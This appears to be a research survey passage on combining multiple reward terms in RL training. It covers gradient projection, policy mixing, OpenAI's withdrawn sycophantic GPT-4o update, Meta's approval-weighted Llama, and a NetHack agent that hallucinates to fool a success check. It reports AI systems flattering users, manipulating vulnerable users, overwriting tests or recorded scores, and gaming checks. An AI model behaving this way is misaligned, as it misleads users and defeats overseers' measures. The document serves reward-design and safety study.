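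*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* compares adding the two rewards with multiplying them, using GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On three test sets, the two methods' scores for usefulness and harmlessness differed by at most 0.01. The training prompts came from Alpaca's collection of general instructions, so probably few of them put the two goals in conflict. The result suggests that the choice of method matters little on ordinary requests, but it doesn't show how much the choice matters on dangerous ones.

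### Conflicting gradients

Another approach keeps the rewards separate until the model update and computes a gradient for each one. If the angle between two gradients is more than 90 degrees, a small step along one lowers the other reward. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) handles such conflicts with projection, which removes from one gradient the part that points against the other.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a help gradient of (1, 0) and a safety gradient of (−3, 4). The part of the safety gradient that opposes help is (−3, 0), so removing it leaves (0, 4). Removing the part of the help gradient that opposes safety leaves (0.64, 0.48). Symmetric projection adds these two results. A projection with priorities changes only the less important gradient. The last two columns show how fast each reward changes for a small step.

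| Method | Update | Change in help | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | −2 | 22 |
| Symmetric projection | (0.64, 4.48) | 0.64 | 16 |
| Projection, help has priority | (1, 4) | 1 | 13 |
| Projection, safety has priority | (−2.36, 4.48) | −2.36 | 25 |

The plain sum lowers the helpfulness reward because the safety gradient is five times as long as the helpfulness gradient. Symmetric projection raises both rewards. When safety has priority, the helpfulness reward falls slightly faster than under the plain sum, so projection with a priority protects only the goal that the designer put first. If the gradients are exactly opposed, symmetric projection removes both, and the model learns nothing. With a priority, the model follows only the gradient of the goal put first.

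Projection does nothing when the gradients are compatible (at an angle of 90 degrees or less). But the longer gradient can still dominate the sum, so ORPG also balances compatible gradients. It rescales each gradient to the square root of its length, adds the results to get a second direction, and moves the original sum part of the way towards it. This adjustment is larger when the gradients are closer in direction, and it doesn't change the length of the update. For example, if the lengths are 9 and 1 and the cosine of the angle is 0.6, the ratio of their contributions falls from 9 to about 7.1 with Fang and colleagues' settings.

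They tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, treating helpfulness and safety as equally important. The table shows average scores on three test sets and includes versions of ORPG without one or both of its parts.

| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| ORPG without balancing | 5.212 | 6.710 |
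| ORPG without projection | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG without either | 5.193 | 6.695 |

Balancing compatible gradients accounted for most of the difference between the full method and the version with neither balancing nor projection. Projection added little, largely because few gradients conflicted. In the full method, no gradients conflicted during the first 66 of 100 training steps, and 19% of pairs conflicted after that. Without balancing, none ever conflicted, so projection was never applied. The small difference between the version with only projection and the version with neither must therefore come from chance variation between runs.

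The experiment thus provides little evidence about projection when conflicts are common. The training prompts again came from Alpaca, and each gradient averaged over many of them, so a few dangerous requests on which helpfulness and safety conflict might barely affect the average.

Fang and colleagues also scored replies to new prompts with the same reward models they used in training. ORPG raised both rewards more than GRPO or GDPO did, but without a held-out measure, it is unclear whether the replies improved or the model became better at exploiting the reward models.

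A second experiment rewarded correct mathematical answers, which are a firmer measure, and gave length a lower priority. ORPG raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 66.7% and shortened responses from 3,165 tokens to 2,554. GRPO shortened them further, to 1,568 tokens, but lowered accuracy to 60.7%. In this experiment, projection mattered more than balancing, since removing projection lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and removing balancing lowered it by 0.5.

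Most of ORPG's lead over GRPO in mathematics came from neither part, since the version without either reached 66.0%. A more likely reason is that all the ORPG versions compared lengths only among correct responses, much as a conditioned reward does. In each experiment, Fang and colleagues had to decide whether to treat the goals as equal or put one first. They treated helpfulness and safety as equal, but a developer who considers safety a strict requirement would put it first.

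### A separate policy for each reward

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* combines the rewards even later, when the model chooses each token. Its method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns what failing on any reward looks like. The policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. For every possible next token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' scores and subtracts the negative policy's weighted score.

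These scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a reply can begin in three ways, leading to compliance, a partial answer or a refusal. The helpful policy gives them probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, and the safe policy gives the reverse. If we leave out the negative policy and weight the other two equally, the partial answer's probability rises to about 53%, whereas averaging the probabilities would leave it at 20%. PRISM can therefore favour a reply that is reasonably likely under both policies over one that is very unlikely under one of them, much as a product of rewards favours the partial answer in the first table.

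In practice, the gains on helpfulness and safety were small:

| Method | Alpaca, usefulness | Alpaca, harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF, usefulness | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, sum | 3.03 | 3.49 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
| GRPO, product | 3.02 | 3.48 | 4.79 | 6.34 |
| GDPO | 2.95 | 3.44 | 4.79 | 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17 | 3.65 | 4.86 | 6.36 |

PRISM's lead was smaller on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related prompts, than on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. If separate policies helped mainly by resolving conflicts between the goals, we might expect a larger lead on the safety prompts. The paper reports no repeat runs for these scores, which appear to come from the same kind of reward models that guided the training. The policies are also not fully separate, because training the positive ones changes the parameters the policies share.

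PRISM still needs weights, but a developer can change them without retraining. In a tool-calling experiment with rewards for correctness, format and length, giving one policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each produced the best result on the favoured reward. The paper doesn't test reweighting on helpfulness and safety, where a weight that suits ordinary requests may be too permissive for dangerous ones. It leaves adapting the weights to different prompts and users for future work.

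## User approval against the main reward in GPT-4o

User approval and candour conflict on only a few prompts, as helpfulness and harmlessness do. People usually like a correct and useful answer, but many dislike hearing that their business plan is bad. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had been trained with an added reward term based on users' ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

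### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman said on 29 April that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

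The problem went beyond compliments. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward term based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not say what the primary signal measured. It also says that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

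The first account gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of OpenAI's training, so they may have influenced earlier versions too.

This explanation comes from OpenAI, which calls it an early assessment. The company published no weights, reward curves or ablations (training runs that leave out one change at a time), so outsiders can't tell whether removing the ratings term alone would have prevented the problem.

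Some support comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The reporters write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked. But they also report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too, and that Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. Unless the March version already relied on ratings in a similar way, the new term worsened an existing tendency rather than creating it.

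### How ratings can outweigh candour

As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the truth is unwelcome on 10% of prompts. The main reward scores quality and candour from 0 to 1, and the approval term is the chance of a thumbs-up. On the other 90%, which are ordinary prompts, training improves the answers and both scores rise.

On the remaining prompts, the model can give a candid reply, which scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.3 on approval, or a flattering one, which scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the total is the main reward plus *v* times approval, flattery gains 0.6*v* and loses 0.5. It therefore earns more whenever *v* is above about 0.83. With *v* at 1, a model that starts out candid changes like this:

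| Prompts | Main reward before | Main reward after | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (90%) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Unwelcome truth (10%) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| **Average** | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Both averages rise, although the main reward falls by more than half on the prompts where candour matters. The main reward's average rises by 0.04, but it would have been 0.05 higher, at 0.81, if the model had improved on ordinary prompts and stayed candid on the rest. A developer who compares only the old and new averages would miss this shortfall.

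Two changes can be harmless separately but harmful together, as the same numbers show. With *v* at 0.5, the candid reply still wins by 0.2. Suppose another change, used without the approval term, shifts the margin by 0.3 towards the flattering reply. The candid reply again wins by 0.2. With both changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.1. This fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI does not explain how memory or fresher data would have favoured flattery.

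Adding a reward term can also weaken an existing one whose weight hasn't changed, especially if the new term's scores vary widely, as readability scores did in the translation experiments.

Flattering users for higher ratings is not strictly a compositional hack, because the approval term would favour it even if it were the only term. The main reward had restrained the flattery but was no longer strong enough to do so. The case resembles Prime Intellect's hidden word in this respect, except that OpenAI had good reason to want users' approval, since, as it notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

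Separate evidence suggests that people reward sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports two large user studies of assistants whose system prompts made them objective or sycophantic to different degrees. Assistants that were much less accurate under conversational pressure got higher ratings for respect and satisfaction than the objective one. The studies found no detectable difference in the quality of the users' finished writing, so better writing did not explain the higher ratings.

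### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. They covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, rather than with cases such as a well-meaning user asking for an opinion on a bad plan.

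OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences between pairs of responses and usage with those of other users. The new reward term used the same kind of ratings, so the ratings were not a held-out measure. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should get more of them in an A/B test, whether or not it has become less candid. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users were also more likely to return daily to this version, which employees called HH. Daily return is a different measure, but flattery could raise it too.

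OpenAI says that a few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and that some worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. In both, the good results with users decided the matter.

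### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an opt-in early testing phase for users. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, but did not say it would stop training on ratings.

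When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy, which had got worse in GPT-4o, and added the score to the reward (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On an offline test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

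These comparisons use that summer's version of GPT-4o, not the one OpenAI withdrew in April. OpenAI does not say whether it used different scorers for training and evaluation, so part of the improvement could come from the model adapting to the scorer.

Less flattery lowered approval among some users, who found GPT-5 colder, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company that measures its success by usage has a reason to give approval more weight, even if the reward includes a sycophancy term.

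### A controlled comparison with heart reactions

Meta has published a comparison that the GPT-4o case lacks, between models that differ only in the weight on user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three such versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. The approval term came from a model that predicted whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

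| Approval weight | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Increase in hearts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 11.4% | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 28% | 2.8% |

As the approval weight rose, hearts increased and helpfulness fell. Safety got slightly worse with either non-zero weight. Only about one response in a thousand gets a heart, so the larger increase, 28%, is about 280 more hearts per million responses. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but this kind of score has no natural zero, so the percentages mean little. They also report only one training run per weight.

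At the highest weight, the model repeatedly said goodbye, even to users who had typed only "ok" or gibberish. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the data used to train the approval model, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. Both approval-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, found HH too eager to keep talking. Training on approval can therefore produce different habits, depending on which reaction the developer counts and when users tend to give it.

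The helpfulness term may have done little to prevent the goodbyes because Han and colleagues used a separate set of prompts for each reward. A needless goodbye on an approval prompt therefore did not directly lower the model's helpfulness reward. They suggest a conditioned reward that would count approval only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test it.

The study supports only part of OpenAI's explanation because it does not measure sycophancy. It shows that putting more weight on approval can reduce performance on another reward, even though Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated in general. Two other findings suggest a risk to candour. The approval model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and training on it made the chatbot's tone more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support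 and casual companionship.

Meta was more cautious with ratings when it trained characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the user signals they tried, they kept only two: the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation. They used these to select good responses for the model to imitate, and they consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

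### Harm to a small share of users

Training for approval can do much more damage when no second reward limits it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. On a social media task, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

The harm may also affect too few people to show up in an average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In some conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement to give in, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If advice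 to the other 98% stays the same, switching from appropriate to harmful advice for the 2% lowers the overall share of appropriate advice by only two percentage points.

Williams and colleagues found that mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even though the model did better on safety evaluations. Using a judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than the model had before training. A sycophancy evaluation like the one OpenAI added may therefore miss this behaviour unless it includes the kinds of users and conversations where flattery earns a higher rating.

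## NetHack agents trained on two rewards that were harmless alone

Two reward terms that barely conflict can also produce a hack if one teaches the system a skill that lets it exploit a flaw in the other. The clearest example comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which a player explores, fights monsters and descends through dozens of levels. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack using a reward based on a language model's preferences. The agents were small game-playing networks, not language models.

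### Turning preferences into a reward

NetHack shows a short message, such as "You kill the newt!", on 10% to 20% of its screens. Klissarov and colleagues took 500,000 pairs of screens from earlier games and asked Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model, which message in each pair, if either, showed more progress. They prompted it to prefer agents that raised their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. A smaller network then learned to predict these preferences, and its score for each message became the Motif reward. Llama 2 never played the game or suggested a strategy.

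Agents received no reward for messages that scored below the median. The reward for any other message was divided by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game, so its second appearance gave an eighth of the reward for the first, and its third gave a twenty-seventh.

In one experiment, the agent also had to find the oracle, a character who lives at least five levels down. Standing next to the oracle earned 50 points and ended the game. The total reward was

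R = 0.1 × Motif reward + 10 × task reward.

Finding the oracle thus added 500 to the total, while a message one standard deviation above average added 0.1 the first time it appeared. Even if it repeated endlessly, that message could earn only about 0.12 in total. Ignoring any discount for delay, an agent would need more than 4,000 different such messages to match the reward for finding the oracle once.

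### Each reward alone, then both

In a post about the result, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (2023), D'Oro summarises three training conditions:

| Training reward | Behaviour | Passed the oracle check |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned nothing useful | Never |
| Motif reward only | Explored, fought and played cautiously | Never |
| Both | Learned to trick the check | About 30% of games |

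An agent that never reaches the oracle earns zero in every game, so the task reward alone gave it nothing to learn from. The Motif reward provided feedback from the first few moves.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried rewarding every message equally and using several established bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations. None of these rewards produced meaningful progress on the oracle task, so Llama 2's preferences added something that a general incentive to explore did not.

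Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) later reproduced part of this result in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. Over five random seeds, agents with only the task reward again failed, while agents that also had a reward based on a language model's feedback did much better. The researchers knew that agents could hack the oracle task but kept it as a hard test of exploration. They report success rates without examining how their agents passed the check. The study therefore supports the claim that a second reward makes success possible, but does not show whether the hack recurred.

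### How the agent passed the check

The check did not ask where the agent was in the dungeon. It looked at the map and declared success if the oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent's. The agent trained on both rewards almost never left the first level. Instead, it learned to:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucination.
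3. Stand next to another monster without attacking it.
4. Wait until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle.

D'Oro calls this wireheading, which means interfering with the signal that determines the reward instead of achieving the goal.

A reader of the post objected that the odds of seeing the oracle while hallucinating were too low. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so a 30% chance would take around 137 turns beside a monster, and a beginner's character would probably die first. According to NetHack Wiki's *Hallucination*, a yellow mold corpse causes only 200 turns of hallucination. If every appearance is equally likely, a character who spent all 200 turns next to a monster would still have only a 41% chance.

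The reader also asked whether the check accepted any character drawn with the same "@" sign, which would have made the trick much easier. One of the paper's two lead authors re-examined the agent's behaviour and replied that only the oracle counted. But pressing Enter changed the monster's appearance without using up a turn, so the monster could not attack and the hallucination did not wear off. The agent could stand still and press Enter until the oracle appeared. Assuming equal odds again, 267 presses give an even chance of seeing the oracle, and 1,000 give about 93%. This explanation fits the wiki's description, in which appearances change whenever the screen updates.

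The reply corrects the paper's claim that the agent has to hope it survives the encounter. If the last step was nearly certain to work, most of the failed games probably went wrong earlier. NetHack Wiki's *Yellow mold* lists the monster as quite rare. The mold can stun an attacker who fails to kill it, and its corpse is poisonous. The agent therefore most needed to stay alive and win fights, which the Motif reward encourages.

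### Rewording the prompt

Klissarov and colleagues then reworded Llama 2's instructions but kept nearly the same meaning. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for a comment on uncertainty, and asked which text was more likely to show improvement. Llama 2 rated the same 500,000 pairs again, and the researchers trained a new reward on its answers.

With that reward added to the task reward, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real oracle. In a separate experiment where the task was to raise the game score, performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that wording matters more when success is narrowly defined. So testing a reward on an open-ended task may not reveal how an agent trained on it will behave on a narrow one.

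Klissarov and colleagues do not identify which preferences made the difference. The original Motif reward may have encouraged particular steps of the hack, besides teaching general skills. Two of the highest-scoring messages they list are offers to eat a corpse, though neither involves a yellow mold. The game also prints "Oh wow! Great stuff!" when a corpse causes hallucination, and a language model might wrongly rate that message as a sign of progress. They do not report how it scored under either prompt. Comparing the two scores would be an easy first test because it would not require training another agent.

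### Where the fault lay

Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to unacceptable behaviour when combined. They had some evidence that the Motif reward was benign by itself. An agent trained on the game score killed its pet in 99.4% of games, partly because this earned points. An agent trained only on the Motif reward killed its pet in 33.4% of games, with wide variation, and still got a higher game score.

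The evidence that the task reward was harmless is much weaker, because the agent trained on it alone never learned to play well enough to exploit anything. The task reward itself was flawed, since its check gave full marks for a hallucinated oracle. A more capable agent might have found the same trick without the second reward.

Pan and colleagues found something similar in their simulated systems, where more capable agents usually exploited faulty rewards better. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply. The Motif reward may have made the NetHack agent capable enough to pass such a threshold. If so, a larger network or better exploration could have had the same effect.

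In NetHack, the agent exploited the original reward term, and the new one, the Motif reward, only helped it do so. A designer who checked the Motif reward for loopholes might have found nothing wrong. This differs from the common warning, noted in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), that each extra term used to guide learning gives a system something new to exploit.

Adjusting the combination to suit the main reward would not have helped either. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) proposes learning how to combine the main reward with extra ones, so that training can ignore an extra reward that leads the system away from the main one. But the hallucinating agent scored well on the main reward, and adding the Motif term had raised the success rate from zero to about 30%. A method that relies on the main reward would therefore have kept the term.

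Klissarov and colleagues addressed the hack directly by repairing the check so that it required the agent to be free of hallucination. Agents trained on both rewards still succeeded sometimes, though less often than before. The skills they learned from the Motif reward were therefore useful for the real task too, and removing that reward to prevent the hack would have lost them.

### Telling enabling from conflict

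Conflict between the two rewards did not cause the hack, although the hallucinating agent superficially resembles one possible outcome of a conflict, a response that scores well on both terms without doing the job. Going down the dungeon to find the real oracle would have earned the task reward and plenty of Motif reward, since messages about descending stairs and discovering passages also scored highly. The rewards conflicted slightly at the end, when the agent had to leave a monster alone although killing it would usually earn Motif reward, but that reward was tiny compared with the 500 points for passing the check.

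Training on each term alone and then on both helps to separate the possible causes:

| Cause | First term alone | Second term alone | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the second term, as with the hidden word "silver" | No hack | Hack | Hack |
| The first term enables a hack of the second, as in NetHack | Skill, but no hack | Little or no learning | Hack, with a higher score on the second term |
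| Incompatible terms | High score on the first | High score on the second | Lower score on at least one |

The key comparison is between each reward term's score in the combined run and its score when trained alone. If the terms are incompatible and training works well on each, combining them must lower at least one score. In NetHack, training on both raised the task score.

Knowing that a hack appears only when two rewards are combined doesn't identify its cause. The short, vague reply to the four-part question also depends on both terms, but there the conciseness term favors the hack, whereas the Motif reward mainly gave the NetHack agent the ability to carry out its hack.

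A fourth run, which Klissarov and colleagues do not report, could distinguish these roles. Researchers could train the agent on the Motif reward first, then remove it and continue with the task reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate, the skills and habits left by the Motif reward would have been enough, without that reward also favouring the hack at that stage. If the hack appeared only while both rewards were active, that would suggest the Motif reward was also guiding the agent towards it or preserving skills that the agent would otherwise lose. This second result would be hard to interpret, though, because even a skilled agent might not come across the trick in time.

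In the example of the vague reply, removing the conciseness reward should remove the pressure to give short, vague answers, though the model might keep giving them for a while.

### The search for a language-model example

D'Oro suspected that similar problems could arise in chatbots, since developers often train them on several rewards at once. As of early December 2026, however, no one appears to have published a language-model experiment in which two rewards each led to acceptable behaviour alone but produced a hack when added together because one taught the model a skill it needed to exploit the other.

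One reason may be that language models already have many of the necessary skills before reinforcement learning begins. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that hacking results from capable models optimising imperfect rewards, not from particular training choices. If a model already has the skills to exploit a reward, it does not need to learn them from a second reward term, so training on the first reward alone may reveal the flaw.

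One reward could still plausibly enable hacking of another when the hack requires a skill the model lacks. Suppose a model is rewarded for passing tests that it could overwrite if it were better at editing files. A second reward for using software tools correctly could teach it to edit files, and it might then overwrite the tests, even though the two rewards don't conflict. Most of the models that Khalifa and colleagues tested did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, which is consistent with this kind of effect but doesn't demonstrate it.

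The closest evidence is about exploits that make other exploits easier to learn. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes. In one, a model reported whether its own answers were correct and was audited only occasionally. In another, it could change its recorded score instead of solving the problem. Models that had learned one exploit generally found others faster, and a model trained on a cheating model's outputs cheated more often.

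These experiments show that training on one reward can prepare a model to exploit another. But the models learned the exploits one after another, not from a sum of two rewards, and what carried over was itself a form of cheating. In NetHack, the skills that the agent used for its exploit were ordinary good play. Testing for cheating during training on the first reward might catch the problem in IBM's games, but it would have detected little in the agent trained on the Motif reward alone.

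## How to build and measure a test of conciseness against answering every part

No published run combines a reward for conciseness with a reward for answering every part, so an experimenter has only partial precedents. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded solutions to school mathematics problems for both accuracy and conciseness, which tended to cut repetition and digressions while leaving enough reasoning to reach the right answer. But each problem had one answer, so a short solution didn't have to leave out anything the question asked for.

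The design below is a proposal, and its predictions are calculated, not measured. It keeps the four-part question from the first example but sets a word limit instead of rewarding every word saved. An experimenter can create or remove the conflict by changing the limit, without changing the questions.

### The word limit

As before, each part takes 30 words and coverage is the fraction of parts answered. The length score is now 1 if the response is within the limit and 0 if it is not. With a weight of 1 on each, the rewards are:

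| Parts answered | Words | Limit 30 | Limit 60 | Limit 90 | Limit 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At a limit of 60, a response that answers two of the four parts earns 1.5, and one that answers all four earns 1. The full response scores higher only if coverage has more than twice the weight of length. At a limit of 120, the conflict disappears because the full response earns both the coverage and length scores.

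If *m* parts fit within the limit, the full response scores higher when the coverage weight is more than 4/(4 − *m*) times the length weight. That ratio is 1.33 at a limit of 30, 2 at 60 and 4 at 90. A response that stays within the limit omits three parts at 30 and only one at 90, but a much smaller coverage weight is enough to make the model exceed the tighter limit. "Severity" could mean either the number of parts omitted or the weight ratio needed to outweigh the limit, so an experimenter should report both.

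A maximum length is better than a target length. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that recommends search queries, warns that a model rewarded for approaching a set number of tokens can fill the space with repetition.

The drawback of a strict limit is that a model that writes 120 words gains nothing by cutting ten. A score that falls gradually above the limit would reward the cut, but it also changes how much the terms conflict. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) gives three such formulas, from strict to lenient. Applied as the length score in the four-part question, with a limit of 60, they give:

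| Length score above 60 words | Score at 120 words | Coverage weight needed for the full response to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1/(words − 59) | 0.02 | 1.97 |
| 60/words | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| log 60/log words | 0.86 | 0.29 |

With the last formula and equal weights, a full response scores much higher than a two-part response. A run with this formula would probably show no omissions, and someone could wrongly conclude that models handle the conflict well. The strict limit is the clearer choice for a first experiment, provided the untrained model sometimes writes responses short enough to earn the point.

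### Naming a part without answering it

If the coverage check gives credit for merely naming a part, the 40-word reply described earlier, with one vague sentence per part, earns 1 for coverage and 1 for length under a 60-word limit. That total of 2 is the highest possible reward, even though the reply answers nothing.

The model can also earn 2 by answering one part in 30 words and naming the other three in ten words each. It can't do so by answering two parts, because two answers and two names take 80 words, which is over the limit. If the limit is raised to 120 words, a full response also earns 2, so naming parts no longer has an advantage. The flaw in the check therefore matters only when the length term is also active and the limit is too low for a full response, which makes this a compositional hack.

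*AffectGPT-RL* reports a similar hack that nobody planted. A model that described people's emotions learned to list many emotion words, because each extra word raised the chance of matching the correct label and synonyms were not penalized. A length penalty discourages that hack, because listing more words makes the response longer. In the four-part question, naming a part instead of answering it makes the response shorter, so the length term encourages it.

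Designers often give a length reward only to correct answers, and the equivalent here is to give it only to responses that cover every part. At a limit of 60 words, a two-part response then scores 0.5 and a full response scores 1, so dropping parts no longer raises the score at any weight. The naming response still scores 2, and its lead over the best honest response grows from 0.5 to 1. No honest response can cover four parts in 60 words, so only responses that exploit the check can earn the length point.

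Other conditioned rewards would have the same weakness if the check were this lenient. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) scores each correct response's length relative to the shortest and longest correct responses to the same question. If naming counted as correct, the naming response would score highest and a full response lowest. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a coding agent, gives a successful attempt full reward up to *N* tokens and 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*) for a longer one of *n* tokens, while a failed attempt gets nothing. If the limit were 60 words, a 120-word response would receive 1 − 0.69α and a naming response would receive 1.

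### Writing the questions

Each prompt could contain a passage of invented facts, for instance about a fictional museum, followed by four questions, such as when the museum moved, where it moved from, who paid and why. Because the facts are invented, neither the model nor a reader can fill gaps from general knowledge. A program can search the response for the required details.

The experimenter needs a strict and a lenient version of the coverage score. The strict version gives credit for a part only if the response contains all its details. The lenient version also gives credit if the response contains the part's name. A program can then flag every part that earned credit from its name alone.

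*Hack-Verifiable Environments* uses the same idea in puzzle games. It surrounds each game with a mock file system that contains planted shortcuts, such as a file with the solution, and records a hack whenever a model reads the file, so no judge has to decide whether hacking took place. The paper acknowledges that reading the file does not establish intent, because a model may open it just to see what it contains. Similarly, naming a part without answering it is not always hacking. A response might say that it left out the funding details for lack of space, and the lenient check would give it credit because it contains the part's name. The experimenter should count these notes separately from vague sentences that pass for answers.

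The 30-word figure also needs testing. If the model drops articles and writes in fragments, a part may take only 20 words. Three parts then fit within a 60-word limit, and the coverage weight needed for the full response to win rises from 2 to 4. At 15 words a part, all four fit, so conciseness and coverage no longer conflict.

To estimate the Pareto front, meaning the best achievable trade-offs between coverage and length, the experimenter can show a stronger model the scoring rule and ask it for, say, 100 responses to each question at each length limit. The estimate consists of the responses with the best combinations of coverage and length that don't mislead a reader. It can only be too low, so the experimenter should add the trained model's best responses and recalculate it after each run.

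### Checking the reward before training

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents checks for reward functions that require no training. The simplest tests whether a reward function ranks two outcomes the same way people do. The paper applied this check to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, comparing a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

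For the four-part question, people could rank an empty response, a two-part response, a full response and a naming response. If they put the naming response last or next to last, the lenient check fails, because it gives that response the highest reward. Comparing rankings this way reveals only faults that someone thought of beforehand, and it doesn't show how serious they are.

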